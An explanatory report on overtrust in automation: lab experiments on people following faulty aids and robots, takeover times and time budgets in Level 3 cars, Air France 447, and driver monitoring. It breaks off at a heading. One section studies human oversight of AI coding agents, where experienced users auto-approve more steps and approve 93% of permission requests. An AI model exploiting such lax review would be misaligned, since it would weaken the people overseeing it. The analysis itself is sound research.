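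Designers need to report both overreliance and underreliance, because a fall in overreliance may only mean that people have become suspicious of all advice. From the top row to the bottom, the share of wrong advice that people follow (overreliance) falls from 100% to 25%, while the share of right advice that they reject (underreliance) rises from 0% to 15%.

Sorting decisions by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it has limits. A person who follows right advice might have reached the same answer alone, so many experiments record one answer before the advice and another after it. Following wrong advice can be reasonable if the person had no evidence against it. The method also needs separate decisions with known right answers, and driving involves few of these.

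### What 500 trips without a failure can prove

Outside the laboratory, people judge a machine mainly by their own experience of it, which is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a driver has made 500 trips without a failure. If each trip independently has a chance p of failure, the chance of 500 clean trips is (1 − p)^500. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/500, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one trip in 167. In general, the bound after n trips without a failure is about 3/n.

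At one failure in 167 trips, someone who drives twice a day would have a failure about every twelve weeks. To lower the bound on the failure rate to one in 10,000 trips, the driver would need about 30,000 trips without a failure, which would take 41 years.

Even this calculation is generous if conditions change, because 500 trips in daylight provide almost no evidence about unlit vehicles at night.

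Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, simulated how trust grows with experience. They asked 110 people to imagine going on a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants chose between an enjoyable jungle trip and a dull drive to a village, where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat and call for help if it hadn't. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks. In the fourth week it failed three days in a row, and the cat died if the participant went to the jungle on those days.

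On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust rose from 5.0 before the safari to 7.2 after one week and 7.8 after three. The average number of checks fell from 3.2 in the first week to 2.3 in the third. In the end, 58% of participants lost the cat. Participants had grown confident even though 21 successful feedings could not rule out a failure rate as high as about one day in seven.

People who lost the cat had not necessarily reasoned badly. The researchers wrote the disaster into the scenario, and without a known failure rate nobody can work out how many jungle trips were worth giving up. The clearer result is that trust grew quickly, with most of the rise coming after only seven feedings.

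### Missed events and wrong advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that compared people who had an imperfect automated aid with people who had none. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events, each of which required a button press. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

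| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave wrong instructions | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other figures from the total. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

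Users still made more correct responses overall with the aid. They made about eleven more on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve it did not. That gain would disappear if a mistake on one of those twelve events did about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the others, which might well be the case in a cockpit.

The participants in the experiment were students at a basic simulator, and their aid mishandled 12% of events, which no airline would accept. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless treated the result as a warning about modern cockpit design.

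The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its reliability. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation among 39 people, but it suggests that correcting someone's estimate of a machine's reliability may not change how often they check it.

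Professionals make the same errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire, and 75% of them did, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. Experience does not reliably prevent such errors. In a 1998 study, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss events that the automation had not announced.

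### Following robots that people had reason to doubt

If people overtrust machines because they have not seen them fail, seeing a failure should make them more careful. Paul Robinette and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a robot that guided people to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. While the participants completed a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarms. The robot then directed participants away from both the route they had taken in and an emergency exit sign.

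All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot. The researchers then made the robot fail more obviously, and some participants heard a staff member say it was broken. Across all versions, 95% of participants either followed the robot or stood beside it. Most of those who followed it said they thought it knew more than they did, or that nobody could or would program a robot to lead people astray. In Lee and See's terms, participants gave more weight to their beliefs about the robot's purpose than to what they had just seen of its performance.

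Serena Booth and colleagues (2017) placed a robot outside locked student dormitories, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who met it alone did so, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the robot appeared to be delivering food, 16 of 21 individuals let it in. Fifteen of the individuals and groups suspected it might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them still let it in.

The low figure for people on their own suggests that being with others and the visitor having a plausible errand mattered more than the visitor being a robot. The study did not include a human stranger for comparison, so it cannot show that people trusted the robot more than they would have trusted a human courier.

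UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a university news release, describes experiments on simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight photographs marked as ally or enemy, each for less than a second. They then saw one of the photographs without its mark and decided whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their decision.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Their share of correct choices fell from about 70% to about 50%, the rate expected from tossing a coin. Boxy robots were almost as persuasive as human-looking ones.

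The researchers had told participants that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong, but not that its advice was random. Participants were right 70% of the time on their own, so changing an answer on the robot's advice made sense only if the robot was right more often than that. But they could not estimate their own accuracy or the robot's, because nobody told them whether their choices were correct.

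### How far staged settings carry over

Staged experiments could exaggerate overtrust, since participants may assume that the researchers will keep them safe and may follow a robot because it is plainly part of the study. Such experiments can also hide overtrust. When Robinette's group ran tests in virtual environments, people did not follow a robot that had failed, but participants in a later test with smoke in a real corridor did. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that people in danger may be more eager to pass responsibility to a machine.

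Pretence cannot explain the dormitory results, because the robot approached ordinary passers-by. Pretence also cannot explain why Patriot crews approved shots at friendly aircraft. The laboratory failure rates are a bigger problem, because researchers need a machine to fail several times within an hour or two, while a good driving system may go for months without a failure that its driver notices. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people follow bad advice than of how often they will do so on the road.

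People's reported trust may not match how they act, even within one experiment. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes a study in which a robot behaved erratically and made odd requests. Participants rated it less reliable and less trustworthy but carried out most of the requests, including some that damaged property or leaked information. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that they had adjusted sensibly to the robot's faults.

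### Product names and advertising

New owners haven't yet seen how a product performs, so its name and advertising can shape what they think it is for. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked more than 2,000 drivers what they thought was safe to do while using five driving systems, which it identified only by name. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names.

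Ullrich and colleagues mention a Tesla driver in China who hit a parked car and said the company's promotion had led him to believe he was buying a self-driving car. Other customers there reported that salespeople had taken their hands off the wheel to show what the car could do. These customers had less reason to blame the advertising than a driver who had just crashed.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive, and Tesla faced a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not impose the suspension. The case did not test whether a different name makes people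 drive more carefully.

The effect of a name may fade with experience. Before their imaginary safari, the participants in Ullrich and colleagues' experiment saw a video of the feeding robot succeeding or failing, and read either enthusiastic or disappointed reviews. Those who saw it succeed began with an average trust of 6.5, compared with 3.5 for those who saw it fail. After a week of their own experience, the figures were 7.6 and 6.8. The reviews had a smaller effect at the start, and it was gone after a week. Neither the video nor the reviews reliably changed how often people checked or how many cats died.

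If names work like reviews, they matter most in the first days of ownership, or to someone who rents a car for a weekend. Their effect may last longer, though, because an owner reads a review once but sees the system's name every day. A name can also influence whether a person tries driving with their hands off the wheel, and each uneventful attempt adds to their trust.

### Stated confidence and disclosed limits

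A machine can display how likely it is to be right in each case, which gives people more information than its past record alone. If its answers are right nine times in ten when it displays 90%, people can adjust their trust from one moment to the next. The figure is useful only if it falls when the machine meets conditions it can't handle reliably, and software that has mistaken an occupied lane for an empty one may still display a high figure.

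In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining a system's limits in advance would help. In October 2025, 418 people in the UK each rated 15 outputs from software that checks photographs of moles for skin cancer. Every output included a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had most influenced the result. Before the task, one group saw no examples, and three others saw confident outputs, unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the output even though the mole was the same.

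The explanation of limits changed how people rated individual outputs compared with seeing no examples, but it did not reliably change their overall trust in the system once the analysis allowed for differences between the groups. People who saw only confident examples gave much the same ratings as those who saw only unconfident ones. Ratings did not move closer to the software's real performance over the 15 cases.

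This lack of learning is less surprising because participants never saw the correct diagnoses. They also only rated the outputs and did not have to decide whether someone should see a doctor, so the trial measured trust, not reliance.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they received beforehand. Each participant received one of five sets of cases. On average, the set explained about 31% of the variation in how closely people's trust in individual outputs matched the software's performance, and the introduction explained about 3% more. But part of that 31% comes from how the trial measured calibration. The software did better on some sets than on others, so people who gave every output the same rating would seem well calibrated on one set and badly on another. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

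A 2025 trial by Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson did measure decisions. Its 400 participants answered logic questions and estimated quantities in images, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The researchers tried three methods of discouraging blind acceptance, which reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. This can happen when a method makes people reject more advice whether or not it is correct, like the person in the earlier example who rejects 27% of it at random.

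Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which this reduced overreliance. But participants in the UC Merced experiments also answered first, and they still abandoned about two-thirds of the answers that the robot disputed. People may also need to be able to recheck the evidence, which these participants couldn't do because the photographs had already disappeared.

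### Practice with failures

Skitka also tested several ways to keep people from following wrong advice and missing unannounced events. 144 students did a similar task alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Some learned they must check each instruction, and others also learned about the errors people tend to make with automated aids.

Neither the prompt nor a second person had any effect, though the second person also had multiplication problems to do. Teaching people about the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the number of unannounced events they missed. An instruction gives trained people an occasion to check the aid, but nothing on the screen shows them when it has failed to announce an event.

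Letting people experience failures during training may work better than describing them. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some trainees to rare failures of a diagnostic aid. These trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though not always thoroughly enough. One bad experience is not always enough. Robinette's participants followed a robot that had failed minutes before, and a week of good experience almost erased the effect of the video of the failing pet feeder. Training with failures probably has to be repeated.

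A carmaker could show buyers, on a test track, that a car travelling above 65 mph fails to slow for a dummy vehicle. This training would teach them about a limit they might otherwise discover only in a crash. But Alberdi (2009) warns that training and new procedures, the favoured responses to apparent overreliance, do not address all of its causes. If an operator skips checks because the schedule leaves no time for them, for example, the schedule needs to change.

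### Software agents that act without review

People now make similar choices about software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. An agent can ask permission before each step that might do harm, and users can often switch these requests off.

Anthropic published usage figures for its programming agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

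The growing use of automatic approval resembles the decline in checks on the pet-feeding robot. However, the interruptions suggest a more favourable explanation, that experienced users watch for signs of trouble instead of approving every step. The usage figures are not enough to decide between these explanations because they omit how many harmful steps each group let through. They also cover only one company's product, whose users are mostly programmers and can often test the result.

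Users who leave permission requests on may not review them closely either. In another 2026 post, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests. They could be judging well, if nearly all the steps were harmless, or clicking "yes" out of habit.

The style of a language model's output is little help in deciding what to check. Ibrahim and colleagues note that invented facts appear in a model's output in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones. They mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that did not exist. Similarly, code may run correctly and still contain a serious security hole.

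### Whether agreement measures trust

The 93% approval rate measures agreement, and research on trust often relies on similar measures. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different things but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people agree with a machine and follow its predictions. A study that uses one measurement for both cannot show that better trust caused better reliance. People may also agree with a machine because they had already reached the same answer or are in a hurry.

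Analyzing responses to right and wrong advice separately distinguishes a careful checker from someone who rejects advice at random, but it does not show why a person followed wrong advice. The reason matters when choosing a remedy. Better information about the machine might help someone who overestimates it, but not Skitka's students, who underestimated their aid and followed it anyway.

Benk and Sokol's main argument is that calibration suits only well-defined decisions, in which someone can establish whether the machine was right. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An app correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker was right to trust the app about distance, but the decision also depended on other things, such as shelter.

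Much of what a driving system does is well defined. For example, whether there is a stopped vehicle in the lane has a definite answer, even if nobody in the car learns it in time. The objection applies more to the decision made before the drive. A tired driver choosing between automated steering and a night in a hotel needs an accurate idea of what the car can do, but also has to judge how long they can stay awake to watch it.

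## Handing control back to a person

At some point an automated car will reach a limit and the driver will have to take the wheel. This transfer of control is called a handover. At Level 2 it can come without notice, but a Level 3 car has to request the handover and keep driving until the driver responds. The time budget is the number of seconds between the request and the moment when it is too late to act.

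### From the alert to the first deliberate action

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a handover into perceiving the request, processing it, choosing a response, getting hands and feet into position, and acting. The table rearranges these steps slightly to separate what a car can measure from what it can't.

| Stage | What the driver does | What the car can measure |
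|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notices the request | Nothing directly |
| Eyes on the scene | Looks at the road and mirrors | Where the eyes point |
| Hands on the controls | Puts down the phone and grips the wheel | Touch on the wheel, pressure on the pedals |
| Understanding | Works out what is wrong and what the other vehicles will do | Nothing directly |
| Action | Brakes, steers or carries on | Steering angle, braking |

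The stages overlap, but drivers usually have their hands back on the wheel before they understand the situation. Gripping a wheel is a practised movement that is the same on every road. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. The time they need to understand the situation depends on what is happening on the road. On an empty straight road one glance may be enough, but a driver whose lane is closed ahead, with a lorry alongside, has to check the mirrors and judge several speeds before moving over.

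A car that treats hands on the wheel as the end of the handover may give up control too early. Liang and colleagues measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually identify this input by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way down. Even such an input does not prove that the driver understands the situation, since a startled person can also jerk the wheel.

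The request itself can delay the second stage. In Pipkorn, Tivesten and Flannagan's *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, thirty people each received four requests on public roads, after five or six minutes of automated driving. They were already looking at the road ahead for 38% of the requests, but they responded to 72% by first looking at the instrument panel, where the message was. A request to drive can therefore draw the driver's eyes off the road. A spoken message, or one projected near the driver's line of sight, might avoid this.

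### How long drivers take

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 people in a simulator took to resume control when nothing was wrong. They travelled at 70 mph, either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system, and were asked to take over every 30 to 45 seconds. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's news release about the experiment, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers were slower and varied more when they were reading. Because nobody was in a hurry, the slowest driver might have responded much sooner in an emergency.

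Most experiments have tested takeovers in emergencies. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, which reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds reported alongside the mean measures how much the averages differed from one another, not how much individual drivers differed, so it doesn't show that nearly everyone responds within six seconds. Some experiments also left out people who never responded, which makes their averages too low.

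Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause and effect.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
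| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

Some of these effects, including those for closed eyes and sound, are based on five or fewer studies. Handheld devices are the easiest factor for carmakers to address. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping them out of drivers' hands wherever an urgent takeover request is possible, and suggest a mounted display instead.

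The first row means that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time to do so. They use the extra seconds to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. A short takeover time is therefore not always a good sign, because the driver may have had no time to look around.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and calculate an average of 1.14 seconds. But manufacturers' test drivers have the job of watching the car, so this average is of little use for predicting how quickly someone reading at Level 3 would take over. Even test drivers may react more slowly with experience. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes data from California in which reaction times rose with the distance a car had travelled, but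 people in the experiments were faster the second time. Both could be true, since drivers are more likely to expect a request soon after a previous one than after thousands of uneventful miles.

In the public-road study by Pipkorn, Tivesten and Flannagan, all 30 drivers switched the automation off within ten seconds of each of four requests. If these 120 responses were independent, the 3/n rule for trials without a failure means that up to one response in 40 could still take longer than ten seconds. Responses from the same driver are not independent, so the study cannot rule out an even higher rate.

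### Why a mean makes a poor time budget

A carmaker that allowed drivers only the mean takeover time would leave a large share of them too little time. Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. Liang and colleagues cite three sources for this, including *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (2023), in which 20 people drove in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco.

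Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data, with an invented median of 3 seconds and mean of 3.4 seconds. The distances are for a car travelling at 130 km/h.

| Time budget | Distance covered | Drivers still not acting, per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 s (the mean) | 123 m | 4,010 |
| 7 s | 253 m | 450 |
| 10 s | 361 m | 80 |
| 15 s | 542 m | 6 |

Extending the time budget from the mean response time to ten seconds removes 98% of the late responses. The 80 that remain could still lead to many crashes if a large fleet made millions of requests a year and the car did nothing else to help. The curve also covers only people who are awake and able to drive. Zhang and colleagues note that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, and warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget.

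Liang and colleagues list 11 studies of fixed time budgets, which recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. Researchers have often used seven seconds, following a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues. Yet the drivers in that study, who had five or seven seconds, steered late, strayed out of their lane, or accelerated and braked two to three times as hard as people who had been driving manually.

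Longer budgets also have drawbacks. One review found that drivers take about 0.27 seconds longer for each second added to the budget, so an extra second gives them only about 0.73 seconds of margin. A request that comes long before any visible reason can also look like a false alarm, which is dangerous if the driver ignores it. Liang and colleagues would like the budget to vary with the driver and the situation. A car could, for example, make the request earlier if its camera shows the driver watching a film. This requires estimating how slow a particular driver will be, which nobody can yet do reliably.

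Eriksson and Stanton's experiment is relevant to routine handovers, such as leaving a motorway at a planned exit. Eriksson warns that giving drivers only as much time to take over as emergency studies do could make them swerve or brake harshly unnecessarily. A planned exit is known many kilometres ahead, so there is no need to rush them.

### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres every second, or 361 metres in ten seconds. If a driver has ten seconds' warning of an obstacle and first brakes when those ten seconds are up, the car will already have reached the obstacle. Stopping under firm braking, at 4 metres per second squared, takes another 163 metres, so this driver needs 524 metres of warning.

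Suppliers of long-range radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, typically advertise ranges of 200 to 300 metres in good conditions. The sensors have to identify an object as well as detect it, and a bend or the lorry in front can hide it. A car at this speed will therefore rarely identify a stopped vehicle ten seconds ahead. It can give ten seconds' notice only of things it has other data on, such as the end of the mapped road.

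UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for Level 3 driving on motorways in Europe, Japan and other countries that apply it. It distinguishes between different reasons for a handover. When it came into force in 2021, it allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

| Situation | What the regulation requires of the car |
|---|---|
| Event known in advance, such as a motorway exit | Make the request early enough to stop before the event if the driver does not respond |
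| Unexpected event, such as missing lane markings | Make the request on detecting it, and keep driving meanwhile |
| Imminent collision | Brake or swerve without waiting for the driver |
| No response from the driver | Begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually a stop, no sooner than ten seconds after the request |
| Severe failure of the car or system | May begin that manoeuvre at once |

The request must also become more insistent within four seconds. The regulation requires a car travelling at 130 km/h to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in just over four seconds. That is too little time for a ten-second handover, but the car can stop within that distance if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. The regulation therefore relies on the car, not the driver, to avoid a stopped vehicle. Georges Massing, a Mercedes-Benz manager, told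 the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International that drivers who are allowed to disengage can't be expected to spot a time-critical danger and take over immediately.

This is a sound principle, but a time budget helps only if the car recognises the danger and asks the driver to take over. Good Morning America reports that Philip Koopman, who writes about the safety of automated vehicles, found a warning about this in the British manual for Drive Pilot, Mercedes's Level 3 system. According to the manual, in rare cases the system may not respond to other road users and so may not request a takeover.

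Requests can also come far too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations that their steering could not handle. On average, one made its request 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. At Level 2 the driver is supposed to be watching and could act before the request, but a driver who waited for it would have no chance of keeping the car in its lane.

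### Which Level 3 cars people can buy

Very few private buyers have been able to choose a Level 3 car. Honda had limited approval in Japan, and in December 2021 Germany approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot, the first such system in Europe. It at first worked only up to 60 km/h. Germany later allowed 95 km/h, a speed at which a car travels 264 metres in ten seconds. In the United States, Mercedes offered Drive Pilot only in California and Nevada. BMW followed in Germany in 2024 with a system limited to 60 km/h, the one whose accelerator problem appeared in the Dutch tests around Düsseldorf.

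It is unclear which Level 3 systems are still on sale in late 2026. Safe Self Drive, an unsigned blog, says that Mercedes paused Drive Pilot for the updated 2026 S-Class and EQS, partly because few customers ordered it. The blog blames the system's strict limits on roads, speed and weather. If this account is right, the newest models lack one of the two Level 3 systems offered in Europe. It is also unclear whether BMW still sells the other in new cars. Older cars with either system may still be on the road.

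The strict limits also made the handovers manageable. In a queue at 60 km/h, a car travels only 167 metres in ten seconds, and if the driver doesn't respond, it can stop without much danger of being hit from behind. A system that worked at 130 km/h in the rain would appeal to more buyers, but it would also have to detect hazards much further away.

### Air France 447, 2009

Pilots usually have more time than drivers to take back control, and much more training. On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people aboard. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust disconnected a few seconds later.

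The 2012 final report by the BEA, the French investigation bureau, shows that when the autopilot disconnected and left the crew in control, the aircraft was in level flight with suitable engine power but no reliable speed readings. The written procedure for this failure was to hold a set nose angle and thrust until the readings returned, which they did within about a minute. Crews of other A330s and A340s had experienced similar failures and continued their flights.

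Within a couple of seconds, one co-pilot said that he had the controls. He then had to deal with a slight roll in turbulence, several warnings and a handling task that he had never practised at that altitude. The BEA attributes his large control movements partly to startle. He pulled the nose up and kept it up, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed towards 38,000 feet.

The aircraft also no longer protected him from this mistake. An Airbus's computers turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, following a set of rules called a flight-control law. In normal law, a pilot who pulls the stick fully back can't stall the aircraft, because the computers limit the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Without reliable airspeed readings, the computers switched to alternate law, which removed that limit and made the aircraft more sensitive in roll. The other co-pilot read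 aloud part of the on-screen message about the change, but neither pilot discussed what it meant for how they were flying.

The stall warning sounded briefly at the start. About 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, it sounded again, continuously for 54 seconds. It then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, and only a valid angle could trigger the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose, the angle became valid and the warning started again. Pulling back could silence it, so a pilot using the warning to judge whether he was helping would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

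The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. None of the three pilots said that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone aboard died.

Papadimitriou and colleagues list the crash among accidents linked to misunderstanding of automation or too much trust in it. Misunderstanding fits the evidence better, because the autopilot had signalled that it was disconnecting and the crew took over immediately. They may have relied on stall protection that was no longer active, but the BEA could not establish what they believed. A longer time budget would have helped them little, because they already had far more than ten seconds and did not identify the problem in that time.

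The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. It recommended that pilots regularly practice flying by hand, approaching a stall, and recovering from one, including at high altitude. Manufacturers and regulators also changed the standard stall recovery procedure. Training had often rewarded pilots for adding power and losing as little height as possible. Under the new procedure, pilots lower the nose first and accept the loss of height.

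From 2016, European airlines had to add training in preventing and recovering from such upsets. A 2013 US rule, prompted more by another 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York, gave airlines until 2019 to train crews in full stalls and unreliable airspeed. These changes address gaps that the investigation found, but serious stalls are too rare for accident figures to show quickly how much the training helps. Startle is also hard to rehearse, because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

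### Shared control and the cliff edge

Better training and more time to take over are meant to make the handover safer. Two other design approaches are meant to avoid it. In the first, shared control, the person and the machine act together all the time. In a car, for example, a motor in the steering column might gently push the wheel towards the middle of the lane. The driver feels the push and can resist it, and there is no sudden return of control because the driver's hands never leave the wheel.

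The other school would give each task wholly to a person or wholly to a machine. Young and Stanton, in *To automate or not to automate*, call this the "cliff-edge" principle. A carmaker would keep the person driving until the technology could do the whole task with perfect reliability, and then switch straight to full automation. In the meantime, it would use the sensors to inform the driver. For example, the sensors that let cruise control keep its distance would instead be used to warn drivers who were closing on the vehicle ahead. Young and Stanton accept functions that work in the background, such as stability control, because nobody has to supervise them.

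The two schools agree that a person should not sit and watch a machine do most of the job. Two Swedish experiments that used the same hazard support this. Participants drove on a test track for half an hour before the car in front pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary dummy car about three seconds ahead. In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) tested one group who steered for themselves with cruise control on, and two groups who could read or use a phone until the car signalled them to take over. They compared the results with those of a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues, whose participants had supervised a system that controlled steering and speed almost perfectly.

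| Before the hazard appeared | Crashed into the dummy |
|---|---|
| Driver steered, car controlled speed | 0 of 15 |
| Car did both, driver supervised, no warning (2018 study) | 28% |
| Car drove, request 9 seconds before the dummy | 0 of 17 |
| Car drove, request 18 seconds before the dummy | 0 of 16 |

If each of the 15 people who steered had had a 28% chance of crashing, the chance of all of them avoiding the dummy would have been less than 1%. In the 2018 study, drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. The request in the 2022 study made it clear that the driver had to act, and it came at least six seconds before the dummy was revealed, so drivers had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road by then.

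The results support shared control insofar as people who kept steering stayed ready to take over. They support only half of the cliff-edge principle. Supervising was the worst arrangement, as Young and Stanton would expect, but letting the car drive itself for a while and then hand over control worked well. This is Level 3, one of the intermediate levels that Young and Stanton would skip.

This result may not generalise far. The participants were Volvo employees who had been told to be ready for a request at any time. A person in the back seat did the "automated" driving, with a steering wheel and pedals the participants could not see. Most importantly, the researchers knew where the dummy was, whereas a real car would have had to recognise the need for a request six seconds before the hazard came into view. Handovers after technical faults, which give no such notice, seem to go worse. TU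 Dresden (2022) reports that people in its study with the testing company DEKRA could only partly take over quickly and safely when the system malfunctioned.

In a 2015 simulator experiment on shared control, Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter had 32 people drive with different kinds of steering guidance. Continuous guidance kept them closer to the middle of the lane than driving unaided, but when the researchers switched it off without warning, the drivers briefly steered worse than normal. Guidance that pushed only when the car strayed more than half a metre had no such after-effect, though it helped less the rest of the time. Shared control evidently reduces the problem of handover but does not eliminate it, because drivers can come to depend on steering guidance as well as on an autopilot. The driver and the steering motor may also push in opposite directions.

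Young and Stanton argue for the cliff-edge principle mainly from earlier research and report no new experiment. They acknowledge the best objection, that waiting could lead to more deaths, and cite models in which automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. This objection is strongest for cars that need no driver and much weaker for Level 2 steering, which has not been shown to reduce crashes.

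The demand for perfect reliability is also a problem, because every machine has limits. If a machine had to handle every situation everywhere, none could ever fully take over from a person. A more useful version of the principle would require the machine to do the whole task within stated conditions, including stopping safely when it reaches their limits, as driverless vehicles must. Young and Stanton cite the Air France 447 crash in support of their principle, but removing the pilots would not have cleared the ice from the airspeed probes. To meet the narrower requirement, the autopilot would have needed to follow the crew's procedure, holding the nose angle and thrust until the airspeed readings returned.

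## Checking that the driver is watching the road

A Level 2 car can't do the whole driving task even on its approved roads, so it is safe only while its driver watches the road. Carmakers check this with a driver monitoring system, a set of sensors and alerts. No sensor can measure attention directly, so these systems detect something that usually goes with it, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes pointing forwards.

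### Torque sensors and cameras

A driver who holds the steering wheel twists it slightly, through the weight of the hands and small corrections, and a sensor in the steering system measures this twisting force, or torque. If the sensor detects no torque for long enough, the car tells the driver to hold the wheel. Power steering needs such a sensor anyway, so the method costs a carmaker little.

The other method uses a camera aimed at the driver's face. Software estimates the position of the head and the direction of the eyes, then assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments or the central screen. If the driver looks away from the windscreen for too long, the system issues an alert.

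| What the driver is doing | Torque sensor | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a phone in the lap, one hand on the wheel | No alert | Alert |
| Watching the road, hands off the wheel | Alert | No alert |
| Reading a phone, with a weight hung on the wheel | No alert | Alert |
| Facing the road but thinking about something else, one hand on the wheel | No alert | No alert |

The camera is better at catching a distracted driver, but neither method catches a daydreamer.

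### Mountain View, 2018

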